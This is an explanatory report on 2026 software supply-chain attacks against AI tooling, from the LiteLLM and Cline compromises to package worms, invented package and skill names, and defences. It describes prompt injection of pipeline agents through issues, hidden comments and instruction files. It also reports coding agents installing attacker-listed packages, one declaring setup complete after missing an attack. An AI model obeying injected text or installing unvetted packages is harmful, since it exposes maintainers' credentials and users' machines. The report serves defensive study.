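LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), identify three causes in *Security Townhall Updates*. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, the keys for PyPI and two Docker image registries were long-lived secrets in environment variables, and the pipeline did not specify a fixed version of Trivy.

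Any one of three changes would probably have stopped the attack. If the scanner had run in a separate environment, it would have found no publishing key. If the key had existed only during publishing, it would not have been there during the scan. If the pipeline had used a fixed version of the scanner, it would have kept running the old, clean one. The attack more likely reached LiteLLM through the malicious scanner itself than through the moved plugin tags, because LiteLLM used CircleCI rather than GitHub's pipeline service.

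According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers appear to have bypassed the official release workflow and uploaded two malicious versions of the package straight to PyPI, so they didn't need to change LiteLLM's source code. Both versions contained malware that collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and SSH keys, and version 1.82.8 also included a file that Python runs whenever it starts. The official Docker image was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its libraries.

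#### How long the packages were available

LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the malicious packages were available before PyPI quarantined them. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM and Telnyx gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, including 1 hour 19 minutes before the first user reported the malware. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM's advice to users covers a longer period, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, by which time PyPI had deleted the packages.

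PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes is more credible than 40 minutes, because PyPI runs the registry and its download count fits the longer period better. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute across all versions. Reaching 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would have required nearly 3,000 a minute for the two malicious versions alone. Over 2 hours 32 minutes, the rate is about 780 a minute, a little under half the normal total. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations were fetching the latest version.

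The number of victims is uncertain because one machine can download a package many times. The malware could also steal only the credentials it found on each machine. The same theft of tokens through Trivy led to malicious releases of a second package, telnyx, which were available for 3 hours 42 minutes. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use keys stolen from one package's users to compromise the next.

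### Trusted publishing, signatures and attestations

Both projects have since adopted trusted publishing, which replaces the stored key with a short-lived credential issued to an identified pipeline. With GitHub and PyPI, it works like this:

1. The maintainers tell PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity.
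3. PyPI checks the statement against the maintainers' registration and issues a short-lived token.
4. The workflow uses the token to upload the package.

There is no permanent PyPI key for a scanner to find. But steps in the same job share permissions, so a malicious step in the publishing job may also be able to request the token. Publishing therefore still needs a separate job. Maintainers can also require a person to approve each release, as PyPI recommends.

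A signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check that a file hasn't changed since it was signed. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, describes signing the project's Docker images. Users need the right public key, and Dholakia advises them to fetch it by commit hash because a tag is safe only while the repository's protection rules hold.

A build attestation is a signed record that links a published file to the source commit it was built from and the pipeline run that built it. A user or installation program that checks the attestation can tell if a release did not come from the project's usual pipeline.

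| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | The registered workflow requested the upload | Who started the workflow, and whether its code was safe |
| Signature | Somebody with the private key signed exactly this file | Whether that person or program should have signed it |
| Build attestation | Which commit and pipeline run produced the file | Whether the commit was legitimate, and who ordered the release |

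These checks would have affected the two March attacks differently. The LiteLLM attackers used stolen access to upload files directly. If the project had used trusted publishing, they would have had no PyPI token to steal, and the uploads would have lacked an attestation from the project's pipeline.

Trivy's attackers triggered the project's own release automation. A registry that checks which workflow published a release would accept one made this way. An attestation would accurately record the pipeline run, and the signature would also be valid if the automation holds the signing key. A malicious release can therefore pass all three checks when an attacker controls the source code or an account that is allowed to trigger a release. GitHub has the same problem with an agent's tool call, because it receives a valid credential but no evidence of who wanted the action.

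A person who approves each release can supply some of that evidence, provided they know what they are approving and somebody has reviewed the code.

LiteLLM announced a rebuilt pipeline on 30 March that combined several of these protections. Scans and tests run in isolated environments, a separate repository handles releases, and PyPI uploads use trusted publishing. Build attestations were planned but not yet in place. The new pipeline still published malware in October 2026.

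### The Cline case

Some maintainers now run agents inside their pipelines to sort new issues or review proposed changes. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue in a public repository, so a stranger's text reaches an agent that has a token and can often run shell commands.

Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, added a workflow on 21 December 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude read each new issue and could run shell commands. The settings let any GitHub user start the workflow. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this to "giving every GitHub user shell access".

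The issue-sorting agent could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not change the code, and its workflow did not hold the publishing keys. However, GitHub let the workflow share a cache, which stores files from one run for later runs to reuse, with Cline's nightly release workflow. Someone who took control of the agent could plant files in the cache, and the release workflow would load and run them with access to the publishing keys, so control of the agent was enough to publish Cline.

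Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token. The page Cline used to check its work did not display the exposed token, so it listed no active tokens.

On 17 February, an unknown party used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the user's machine. It remained the current version for about eight hours. Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data. Its post-mortem explains how an attacker could have reached the token through the agent but does not establish when the unknown party took the token.

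Cline has removed the issue-sorting agents and no longer uses caches in workflows that handle publishing keys. It publishes to npm only through short-lived credentials, with an attestation for each version. It also tests that an old key has stopped working instead of trusting a management page. Such a test would have helped Trivy too. In both cases, the maintainers knew about the exposure more than a week before the malicious or unauthorised release, which was still possible because they had not replaced all the credentials.

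### How many pipeline agents are exposed

Cline's settings were unusual but not unique. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 13,392 workflows that use AI plugins. They built a program that traces whether text from issues, comments and proposed changes can reach an agent's prompt, or pass through a model's answer into a later script. The program reported 519 weaknesses, and the researchers confirmed that 496 were exploitable, including 343 that were previously unknown.

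The 496 cases equal about 3.7% of the number of workflows. They vary in severity and include cases where an attacker can only make an agent attach the wrong label to an issue.

Wang and colleagues also found that only 21 of 1,033 plugins offer a setting to control who may start them. The problem is smaller than this count suggests, because 301 of the plugins do not use a language model and only 160 contain agents. The most popular plugin, Anthropic's, has such a setting and accounts for 5,212 of the workflows. The setting helps only if the maintainer leaves it strict, and Cline, which used Anthropic's plugin, changed it to let anyone start the plugin.

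In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) examined 9,265 current agent workflows in active repositories. Of those that an issue or comment can start, 85% limit who can trigger them. Only 19% declare the token's permissions, and only 24% of the vendors' plugins in them are pinned to a commit hash. Maintainers seem to pay more attention to who can start an agent than to what it can do afterwards. This leaves a weakness if a trusted person asks the agent to read an issue written by a stranger.

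The problem is worse for a type of workflow that can expose a repository's secrets to outside contributions. Of 327 such workflows with agents, only 55% restrict who can start them. These figures come from the workflow files, so they don't include protections that a maintainer has set elsewhere.

#### Tests on live pipelines

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether exposed agents obey injected instructions by running eleven attack scenarios on real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. The workflows used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. At least one severe attack succeeded against each provider's agent in the configurations tested. The researchers had changed the event that starts Google's workflow so that outside contributions could reach its secrets, which makes the Google result less representative of normal use.

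The most serious attacks used the project's instruction file rather than instructions hidden in an issue. Coding agents read this file when they start and treat it as coming from the operator. If the pipeline fetches a stranger's proposed change before starting the agent, the stranger can supply the file, and the agent then reviews the change under the stranger's rules. A maintainer can prevent this by loading instructions only from the project's accepted code.

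Simulated tests miss many of the attacks that work on real deployment pipelines. Of 14 such attacks, one widely used simulator predicted that ten would fail, and two others predicted that all 14 would. The simulators did not reproduce where real pipelines store their credentials, and that location often determined whether an attack worked.

#### Attacks in public repositories

Real attempts to prompt-inject coding agents are rare so far. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the maintainers' own agents, and one in five named the target's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently studied the project.

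When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments. Cline's agent, however, was vulnerable to instructions in a visible issue title. The researchers searched only for hidden text, so they would have missed such an attack, and removing hidden comments would not have stopped it.

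Nakibly and Babo also found a newer risk in projects that coordinate their own agents through hidden notes in public discussions, a practice that grew fivefold in four months. In ten projects, they found 47 notes that record an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can write a similar note, so an agent that relies on such notes may treat a stranger's text as permission to proceed. An approval that leads to a release needs to come from a source that outsiders cannot write to, such as GitHub's own record of who gave it.

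## Library imports: third-party code that runs with the agent's permissions

When a Python program imports a library, the library's code runs in the program's own process, so it can open every file, read every environment variable and make every network connection that the program can. Python has no setting that gives an imported library fewer permissions than the program that imports it.

In an agent, a library can also bypass the limits the tools impose. A read-only mail tool stops the model from sending mail, but a library in the same program doesn't need to use the tool. It can take the tool's login and make any request the mail service accepts. Like a shell tool, it can do anything allowed by the credentials it can reach.

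Installing an average npm package means trusting 79 third-party packages and 39 maintainers, according to an earlier finding cited in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026).

### Installation, import and startup

Whether malicious code in a library affects people who never use the library depends on when the code runs.

| When the code runs | What triggers it | Victim installs the library but never imports it | Victim imports it but never calls it |
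|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | The installer runs a script from the package | Exposed | Exposed |
| Import | A program, or another library, imports it | Safe | Exposed |
| Python startup | Any Python program starts in the same environment (the set of libraries installed together) | Exposed | Exposed |

npm packages can include a script that runs before installation finishes. With Python it depends on the format. A source package can contain a build script that pip, Python's installer, runs. A wheel, the ready-built format, is only unpacked, so its code has to wait for an import or a startup.

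*CHASE* (2026) cites a study in which 87.6% of malicious packages ran their code at installation or import. Attackers could also hide code in a function that runs only when called, but they rarely need to.

### The mistralai package

On 12 May 2026, an attacker published version 2.4.6 of mistralai, Mistral AI's Python library, on PyPI, where it stayed for about three hours. According to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), the malicious code ran at import, only on Linux, and started a background process that collected credentials. Importing the library could therefore expose a program's keys even if the program never used it.

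The malicious code had no chance to run in the LiteLLM gateway. LiteLLM forwards requests to Mistral's models, but it does so by sending its own web requests to Mistral's service and neither installs nor imports the library.

A machine that had the bad version on disk but never imported it would also have escaped. LiteLLM accordingly tells people to treat their secrets as stolen if they installed *and* imported version 2.4.6. Mistral AI recommends replacing every secret accessible from any system where somebody installed it. This stricter advice seems wiser because it is hard to prove that nothing imported a library. A test suite or another library that depends on it might have done so.

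The mistralai project's normal pipeline already used trusted publishing. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) reports that the upload bypassed that pipeline and that the repository has no matching commit or release run. PyPI presumably still accepted some other credential, and Mistral AI found that the attack involved a developer's compromised device. Trusted publishing helps much less if older upload methods still work.

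### The agent-framework package

The agent-framework package, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, has about 190,000 downloads a month. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions. Python reads certain configuration files at every start to find its libraries, and a line in one of these files can also run code. Each malicious version added such a line, so its code ran whenever Python started.

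The code therefore ran when a developer started any Python program in that environment, including pip. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) relays a warning that uninstalling the package with pip runs the malicious code again. The malicious versions still loaded the framework's genuine core, so applications kept working and users had no reason to suspect anything.

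KIberblick's *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (2026), citing the security company StepSecurity, reports that PyPI quarantined the first version after about 31 minutes. The attacker uploaded the second version two minutes later, and it stayed available for about eight minutes. Quarantining the first version evidently had not stopped the attacker from publishing.

At the package's usual rate, about 170 downloads would have occurred in those 39 minutes, though some would have been of older versions. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free web service that capped requests. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz established that the service captured at most 50 transmissions. The number of victims may be lower, because one machine could send data each time Python started. But a single transmission could contain many working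 credentials. The code collected secrets from saved files and from the environments of other running programs, so moving a key into a separate program under the same account would not necessarily have protected it.

The second version also tried to obtain new credentials. Some GitHub jobs can exchange a signed statement of their identity for access to Microsoft's Azure cloud, much as they do with PyPI under trusted publishing. The malicious code, running inside such a job, could make the same request even if no credentials were stored.

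How the attacker gained access is still unclear. According to Read, the repository has no release matching the first malicious version, which suggests that somebody uploaded it directly. KBY Technologies reported on 22 November that Microsoft had not explained what happened.

### Packages that models invent

In both cases the attacker had to get into an existing project. An attacker can avoid that step if a model recommends a library that does not exist. Anyone can register the unused name on PyPI or npm, publish malicious code under it, and wait for people or agents to install it on the model's recommendation. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

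In the standard measurement, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The study found 205,474 different invented package names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. The best 2024 model reached 3.6%, so commercial models have improved little. The main change is that DeepSeek, the only open model in the test, no longer does worse than the others.

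These rates are lower than those in earlier versions of Churilov's paper, which counted some correct imports as invented packages because Python libraries often have one name on PyPI and another in import statements. The November version checked every name against the live registries. Its rates may understate how often the newer models invent packages, because the old prompts could have been in their training data.

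All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models, though the registries' rules block some of these names.

So far, few people seem to be registering the package names that models invent. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 had been registered within about six months. One carried malware, two were empty placeholders, and nobody inspected the other 22, which may include harmless projects and names that defenders reserved. A list of the names all five models invent had accidentally been public for most of that time. Churilov found no sign that this led to more registrations, but the comparison was too small to detect anything less than a rise from about 1% to about 10%.

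There is an older danger too. The models suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

#### From a suggestion to an installation

Package names invented by models can spread through text that agents read. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered react-codeshift, an npm name that resembles two real tools. The package had never existed, but 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for agents to run it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces them all to one commit from October 2025 that added 47 model-written skills, apparently without human review. People then copied the skills, and one user translated them into Japanese.

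After the first day, the empty package received one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these downloads to agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but the count would also include any people who pasted the same command.

*Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) reports that three coding agents, given prompts designed to encourage invented package names, ran the resulting installation in 28% to 43% of cases. Because the prompts deliberately steered the agents, these rates are weak evidence of how often agents do this in ordinary work.

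### Agents that install what the documentation lists

More often, an agent installs whatever a project's setup instructions list. Bagmar and Saraf tested what happens when an attacker has edited those instructions. They asked coding agents to install a project's libraries, without mentioning security, and counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything.

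The table shows some of their results. In the first attack, the instructions contain a plausible misspelling of a real package's name, such as one with a missing hyphen. In the next two, they direct the agent to an unfamiliar registry, either on the same machine or on the internet. In the last, they specify an old version with a published security flaw.

| Model and agent program | Plausible misspelling | Local registry | Internet registry | Flawed version |
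|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Copilot CLI | 30 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 19 of 30 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Copilot CLI | 25 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 29 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| Cursor's automatic choice | 2 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 |

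Agents were much better at noticing wrong package names than wrong sources. Companies often run their own registries, so an instruction to use an extra one looks routine. When Opus caught the local registry, it had downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and read the code. In a run where Sonnet missed the attack, it followed the instructions and reported that setup was complete.

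The results also depended on the agent program. Opus caught the local registry in every run with Claude Code, but in only nine of 30 runs in a larger repeat with Copilot CLI. Sonnet caught the internet registry more often with Copilot CLI than with Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the difference for Opus to a pause before Claude Code runs a command, and the difference for Sonnet to security instructions in Copilot CLI. These explanations are less certain than the differences themselves, because changing the agent program changes the prompt, tools and approval steps all at once.

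No agent refused a version with a known flaw. Opus named the flaw afterwards in 28 of 30 runs with Claude Code, so it had the relevant knowledge but used it too late.

Adding security instructions to the prompt helped only with the risks those instructions mentioned. On three OpenAI models, prompts about names and sources raised detection of a registry hidden in a requirements file from zero to as much as 93%, but detection of the flawed package version stayed at zero. Bagmar and Saraf found that a fixed program that checks names, sources and versions before installation catches most of what the models missed, without relying on the model to look for these risks.

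### MCP servers and skills as dependencies

A third-party MCP server is also a dependency, and it often holds its own credential. Its tool descriptions enter the model's input, so a bad server can influence the model as well as run code.

Operators have fewer ways to check these servers than to check libraries. In ordinary code, an analyst can see where a program calls a library, and a scanner can compare the library's version with a database of known flaws. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found no standard configuration file listing the servers an application uses, and no vulnerability database for them. The model also decides at run time which of a server's tools to call.

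A scan from November 2026 covers 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) used a language model to propose possible weaknesses and then filtered them with fixed rules, which produced 27,123 risk reports. The researchers tested 150 of these reports, from 100 servers, in a sandbox and confirmed 124.

About three in ten reports involved a chain of tools. In the 19 chains the researchers confirmed, calling only the last tool never produced the harmful effect, so an operator who reviews each tool separately could approve every step of an attack. The confirmed sample is small, and a confirmed weakness doesn't mean anyone has exploited it.

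Earlier scans produced lower figures because they looked for different problems. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites two of these scans. One found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers. The other focused on naming attacks and metadata, and identified 833 vulnerable servers across 67,057 registry entries.

#### Skills

Users install a skill by copying its folder to where the agent looks for skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that the skill then runs in the agent's existing session, with the agent's command line, files, network access and credentials. Most skills don't declare this authority in a form that users could inspect beforehand. Installing a skill therefore lets a third party direct how the agent's existing permissions are used, without formally granting the agent any new ones.

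Estimates of how many skills are malicious differ by a factor of more than a hundred:

- One study of 31,132 skills, which *Beyond Maliciousness* cites, judged about one in 20 likely to be malicious from their text and code.
- Another collected 98,380 skills and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or 0.16%.
- *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a report by the technology company Cisco of more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, roughly 20% of that registry.

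The first figure probably includes false alarms, and the second leaves out anything that did not misbehave during testing. The third reflects mass uploads to one registry. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 247 belonged to a single campaign to steal cryptocurrency, most of them from one account. One person's uploads can sharply raise a registry's percentage of malicious skills, so that percentage is a poor guide to the chance that a popular skill is malicious.

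Of the 703 skills, 86.3% had instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. The skill's text could look harmless while the malicious code was somewhere else. Skills also run in the middle of a user's task, when a request for a password can look like an ordinary login step.

#### Skills that do not exist

Models invent skill names too, and more often than they invent package names. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, sent 15,000 prompts to four models and eight agents. On average, 36.9% of the distinct names an agent recommended matched no skill in the registries or on GitHub. The models had instructions to leave the answer empty if they were unsure. Nearly all could search the web, but this did not solve the problem, because a search for an invented name often finds a real tool with a similar name.

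This percentage is not comparable with Churilov's because Yuan and colleagues counted each name once, however often an agent recommended it, while Churilov counted every mention. Many of the questions also came from internet forums and had no suitable skill, which gave the models more opportunity to invent one. But the rate was 29.4% even for prompts based on descriptions of real skills.

An attacker would want invented library names that recur. Across repeated prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common invented name 7.8 times out of ten. Asking a model to verify names was no better than random guessing.

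Giving the models a searchable list of real skills cut the rate from 40.8% to 3.2%. However, even the best-defended system found the right skill only about one time in six, and much of its safety came from not answering. Yuan and colleagues want registries to reserve commonly invented names, which would help even users whose agents have no defence.

### Packages that spread themselves

The mistralai release was part of a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. A package worm turns the stolen credentials into its means of travel:

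1. Somebody installs or imports an infected package.
2. The malicious code searches the machine for credentials.
3. If it finds a key that can publish packages, it adds itself to the packages that the key controls and publishes new versions.
4. Other people install those versions, and the process repeats.

Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, notes that the attacker needs to act only at the beginning. Most machines have no publishing key, so the worm steals their secrets but can't use them to infect others. It depends on maintainers' computers and release pipelines to keep spreading, which is a good reason to keep ordinary development and agent work off any machine that can publish.

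In August 2026, a worm called ChainDrop spread through npm, starting with keyv, a storage library with 154 million downloads a week. It ran when an infected package was installed. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian report based on StepSecurity's analysis, counts 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives Aikido's much higher count of packages. The two companies may have counted at different times or in different ways.

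*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the packages together had more than two billion installations a month. This figure reflects the packages' normal popularity, not how many people installed a malicious version.

The attackers had compromised keyv's release process on GitHub, so the first malicious version came from the genuine pipeline, as with Trivy in March, and trusted publishing did not stop it.

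ChainDrop also wrote itself into the configuration files of coding agents and editors. Another worm, Miasma, used such files to run without the developer installing anything. In June 2026, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories after an attacker added files that ran malicious code when a developer opened the project in a coding agent or editor, as Kurmi (2026) reported for StepSecurity. A developer who opens an unfamiliar repository in an agent to review it before installing anything could therefore already have run malicious code.

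Some operators turn off installation scripts, which blocks one route for malicious code. However, Antipov (2026) reports in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* that a worm appeared in npm and PyPI simultaneously in September and activated only when somebody ran the code normally.

### Lockfiles, hashes and private mirrors

A lockfile lists the exact version of every library a program uses, including the libraries that its libraries need. If an operator had created one before 17 November and installed from it, a build that evening would have fetched the clean version of agent-framework. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* warns that a build with a loose requirement, such as "version 1.26 or later", would have fetched the malicious one.

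A lockfile can also pin a malicious version. Mistral AI told users to look for the malicious version in their lockfiles, container images, caches and private copies, because PyPI's removal did not affect those. An operator who updated the lockfile during the three-hour window could have kept installing that version from a cache or private copy.

Most lockfiles can also record a hash of each package file, and the installer rejects a file with a different hash. This stops a compromised mirror or an unfamiliar registry from substituting another file under the same version number. Like a commit hash, a file hash doesn't protect against an original that was already malicious. It also fails if the attacker can edit the lockfile, much as Bagmar and Saraf edited setup instructions in their tests.

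A private mirror is an organisation's own registry, with copies of approved packages. An agent that can install only from the mirror cannot fetch a package that somebody recently registered under an invented name. This works only if the mirror replaces the public registry. If pip can use both, it installs the highest version it finds, so an attacker can publish a package on PyPI with the same name as a private one and a very high version number. Bagmar and Saraf cite earlier research that used this method to compromise Apple and Microsoft. The operator also needs to block other registries at the network level, because an agent may follow instructions to use one.

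### Fewer libraries and isolated installation

LiteLLM avoided the mistralai attack by writing its own requests to Mistral's service instead of importing the library. Replacing a library this way makes sense when it only wraps a few simple web requests, but it would be a bad idea for encryption, where home-made code is likely to contain worse flaws than the library. Removing libraries that a program no longer uses carries no such risk, and the agent-framework case shows that this is clearly worth doing even for libraries that nothing imports.

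Isolated installation, which runs the installer in a closed environment without credentials, would have left ChainDrop's installation script with little to steal. It would not have stopped mistralai or agent-framework, whose code ran later, when the program started or imported the library with its real keys available. The program must therefore also run with few credentials. A credential broker helps by keeping keys away from the library, though the library may still be able to send requests through the broker.

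The *Announcement* of pip 26.2 describes experimental support for isolating build steps in virtual environments. The word "isolating" can mislead, because a virtual environment keeps one project's libraries apart from another's but doesn't stop code inside it from reading the user's files and keys.

### Waiting before installing a new release

Most malicious releases disappear quickly, so an operator can avoid many of them by waiting before installing new versions. Version 26.1 of pip, released in April 2026, lets users exclude anything published within a chosen number of days. Willison (2026) tested this with a four-day wait on his own package, whose version 0.31 was three days old, and pip installed version 0.30 instead.

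*pip v26.1 adds support for “Relative Dependency Cooldowns”*, a newsletter post, states that the registry removes the vast majority of malicious uploads within hours. In the cases here, the agent-framework versions lasted 31 and eight minutes, mistralai about three hours, and the March LiteLLM versions about two and a half hours, so a one-day wait would have avoided all of them. daily.dev's *Pip 26.1 Ships Dependency Cooldowns and Experimental Lockfile Support* mentions research in which a seven-day wait would have blocked eight of ten attacks. The sample is small, and attacks that people notice quickly are more likely to be included.

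Malicious packages can go undetected for longer than a waiting period lasts. *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported on 3 December that Island, a browser company, had uncovered a campaign active on PyPI for ten weeks, since 25 September. The attacker split the malicious code between two packages from different accounts. The code stayed encrypted unless the program had already loaded a library that developers commonly use, so a scanner testing one package alone did not detect it. Some of the eight packages were newer, but a seven-day wait would probably have offered little protection against the older ones.

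If everyone waited seven days before installing a new release, some attacks would take longer to discover. A user, not a scanner, first reported the LiteLLM malware in March. Waiting would still help, because automated scanners can examine a release before anyone installs it, but attacks designed to fool scanners would go undetected for longer.

The more immediate drawback is that waiting delays security fixes. If a project fixes a serious flaw on Monday, a seven-day wait leaves its users exposed until the following Monday, and the published fix may show attackers where the flaw is. A sensible policy is to wait by default and make an exception for a specific release when a separate security advisory confirms that it fixes a flaw. The release's own description is not enough, because an attacker can label malware as an urgent fix.

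Before making the exception, somebody should check that the release matches a commit and a pipeline run in the project's repository. That check would have caught the malicious mistralai and agent-framework versions, but not ChainDrop's first release, which came from the genuine pipeline.

An agent that writes its own installation commands can omit the waiting period, and one of Bagmar and Saraf's attacks made pip read a different configuration file. Enforcing the wait on the mirror is safer because the agent cannot change the mirror's settings. The mirror should also refuse versions with known flaws, since a rule that only delays new releases would still let agents install vulnerable old ones. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study of 117,062 dependency changes in which agents chose a vulnerable version 2.46% of the time and people 1.64%.

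## The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026, step by step

An attacker used a leaked key to get into a platform for running agents. The GitHub token that the agents used there gave the attacker control of the LiteLLM gateway's release pipeline. On 21 October 2026, the pipeline published a version containing credential-stealing malware, which reached other people's machines.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the project's root-cause analysis of 23 October, gives the fullest account. It replaces the status updates that LiteLLM posted during the investigation, some of which were wrong. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (PyTorchKR, 2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, repeats an early theory that the attacker found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM deployment. The investigation instead traced the first stolen token to the agent platform.

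### A master key that stayed active

On 27 May, somebody committed a configuration file to a public LiteLLM repository. It contained the master key to the company's deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool for running and coordinating agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys they needed to revoke, but never revoked the master key.

Wang's analysis links to the overwritten commit, so people with its address could evidently still open it in October. The attacker first used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak.

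LiteLLM already knew about the leak, so a better scanner for leaked secrets would not have helped. It needed to test that the old key had stopped working, as Cline began to do after its own incident. Trivy's maintainers had also failed to test this earlier in the year.

### The token that let agents propose code

The Agent Platform was an experiment in which agents on LiteLLM's own servers proposed code changes on GitHub for people to accept or reject. The agents needed a GitHub credential, so LiteLLM gave the platform a token from GitHub's command-line program. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, the account that groups its repositories and members. Nobody had set up a separate account for the agents or narrowed the token's scope.

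The agents' task required them to read certain repositories, add branches (separate lines of changes) and propose that maintainers merge them. The token also allowed everything else its owner could do in every repository, including turning off the rules that protect the code. Normally someone other than the proposer decides whether to merge a change, but anyone with this token could do both.

GitHub asks owners to confirm their identity again before some sensitive actions. This did not stop the attacker, because GitHub exempts tokens from the command-line program. It treats them as having already passed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

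The platform's design may have made the token seem safe. According to besthub.dev's *LiteLLM Agent Platform*, agents receive only a placeholder, and a vault swaps in the real token when a request leaves. This setup, called a credential broker, keeps the token away from the model. If LiteLLM's own deployment worked this way, the broker protected the token from the agents but not from somebody with the platform's master key. Like any broker, it also didn't limit what a hijacked agent could do with the token.

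Wang does not mention any model error or prompt injection, so the way the attacker got in can fairly be called an ordinary key leak. But the leak was so damaging because LiteLLM had given its agents the owner's access for a job that needed much less.

### The theft of two maintainers' tokens

The attacker took the owner's token from the platform on 10 October and used it the same day to steal more credentials. At 22:11 and 22:12 UTC, the attacker added commits to throwaway branches in two repositories (The Hacker News, *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens*, 2026). These commits started workflows that collected the secrets available to LiteLLM's pipelines and sent them out. The attacker deleted both workflow runs a few minutes later.

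The secrets included GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. These tokens came from the same command-line program as the owner's token, which suggests that LiteLLM had also let its pipelines use people's personal logins. The attacker also obtained credentials for several other internal systems and searched those systems for more credentials, mainly keys for running language models.

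The owner's token was already more powerful than either engineer's, but the extra tokens let the attacker propose a change under one name and approve it under another, which looks like normal work in the logs.

### The altered release source

After the March compromise, LiteLLM had moved its release process to a repository separate from its main code. The attacker tried to make this release repository fetch the package from a different source, but LiteLLM strictly limited who could approve changes, so the attacker could not get approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to override the restrictions and push the change directly. The new source was a lookalike repository whose name differed from the real one's by one hyphen.

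The release still needed approval. Normally, an authorised engineer starts a release and an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes more often, letting any engineer approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

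| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections and changes the release source |
| 11:39 | The pipeline starts publishing version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the Docker images |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting records of the pipeline runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
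| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the Docker images |

The package was available for 1 hour 44 minutes and the Docker images for 2 hours 34 minutes. Machluf reported the attack 27 minutes after publication, but nearly an hour passed before LiteLLM learned of it, at almost six in the morning in California.

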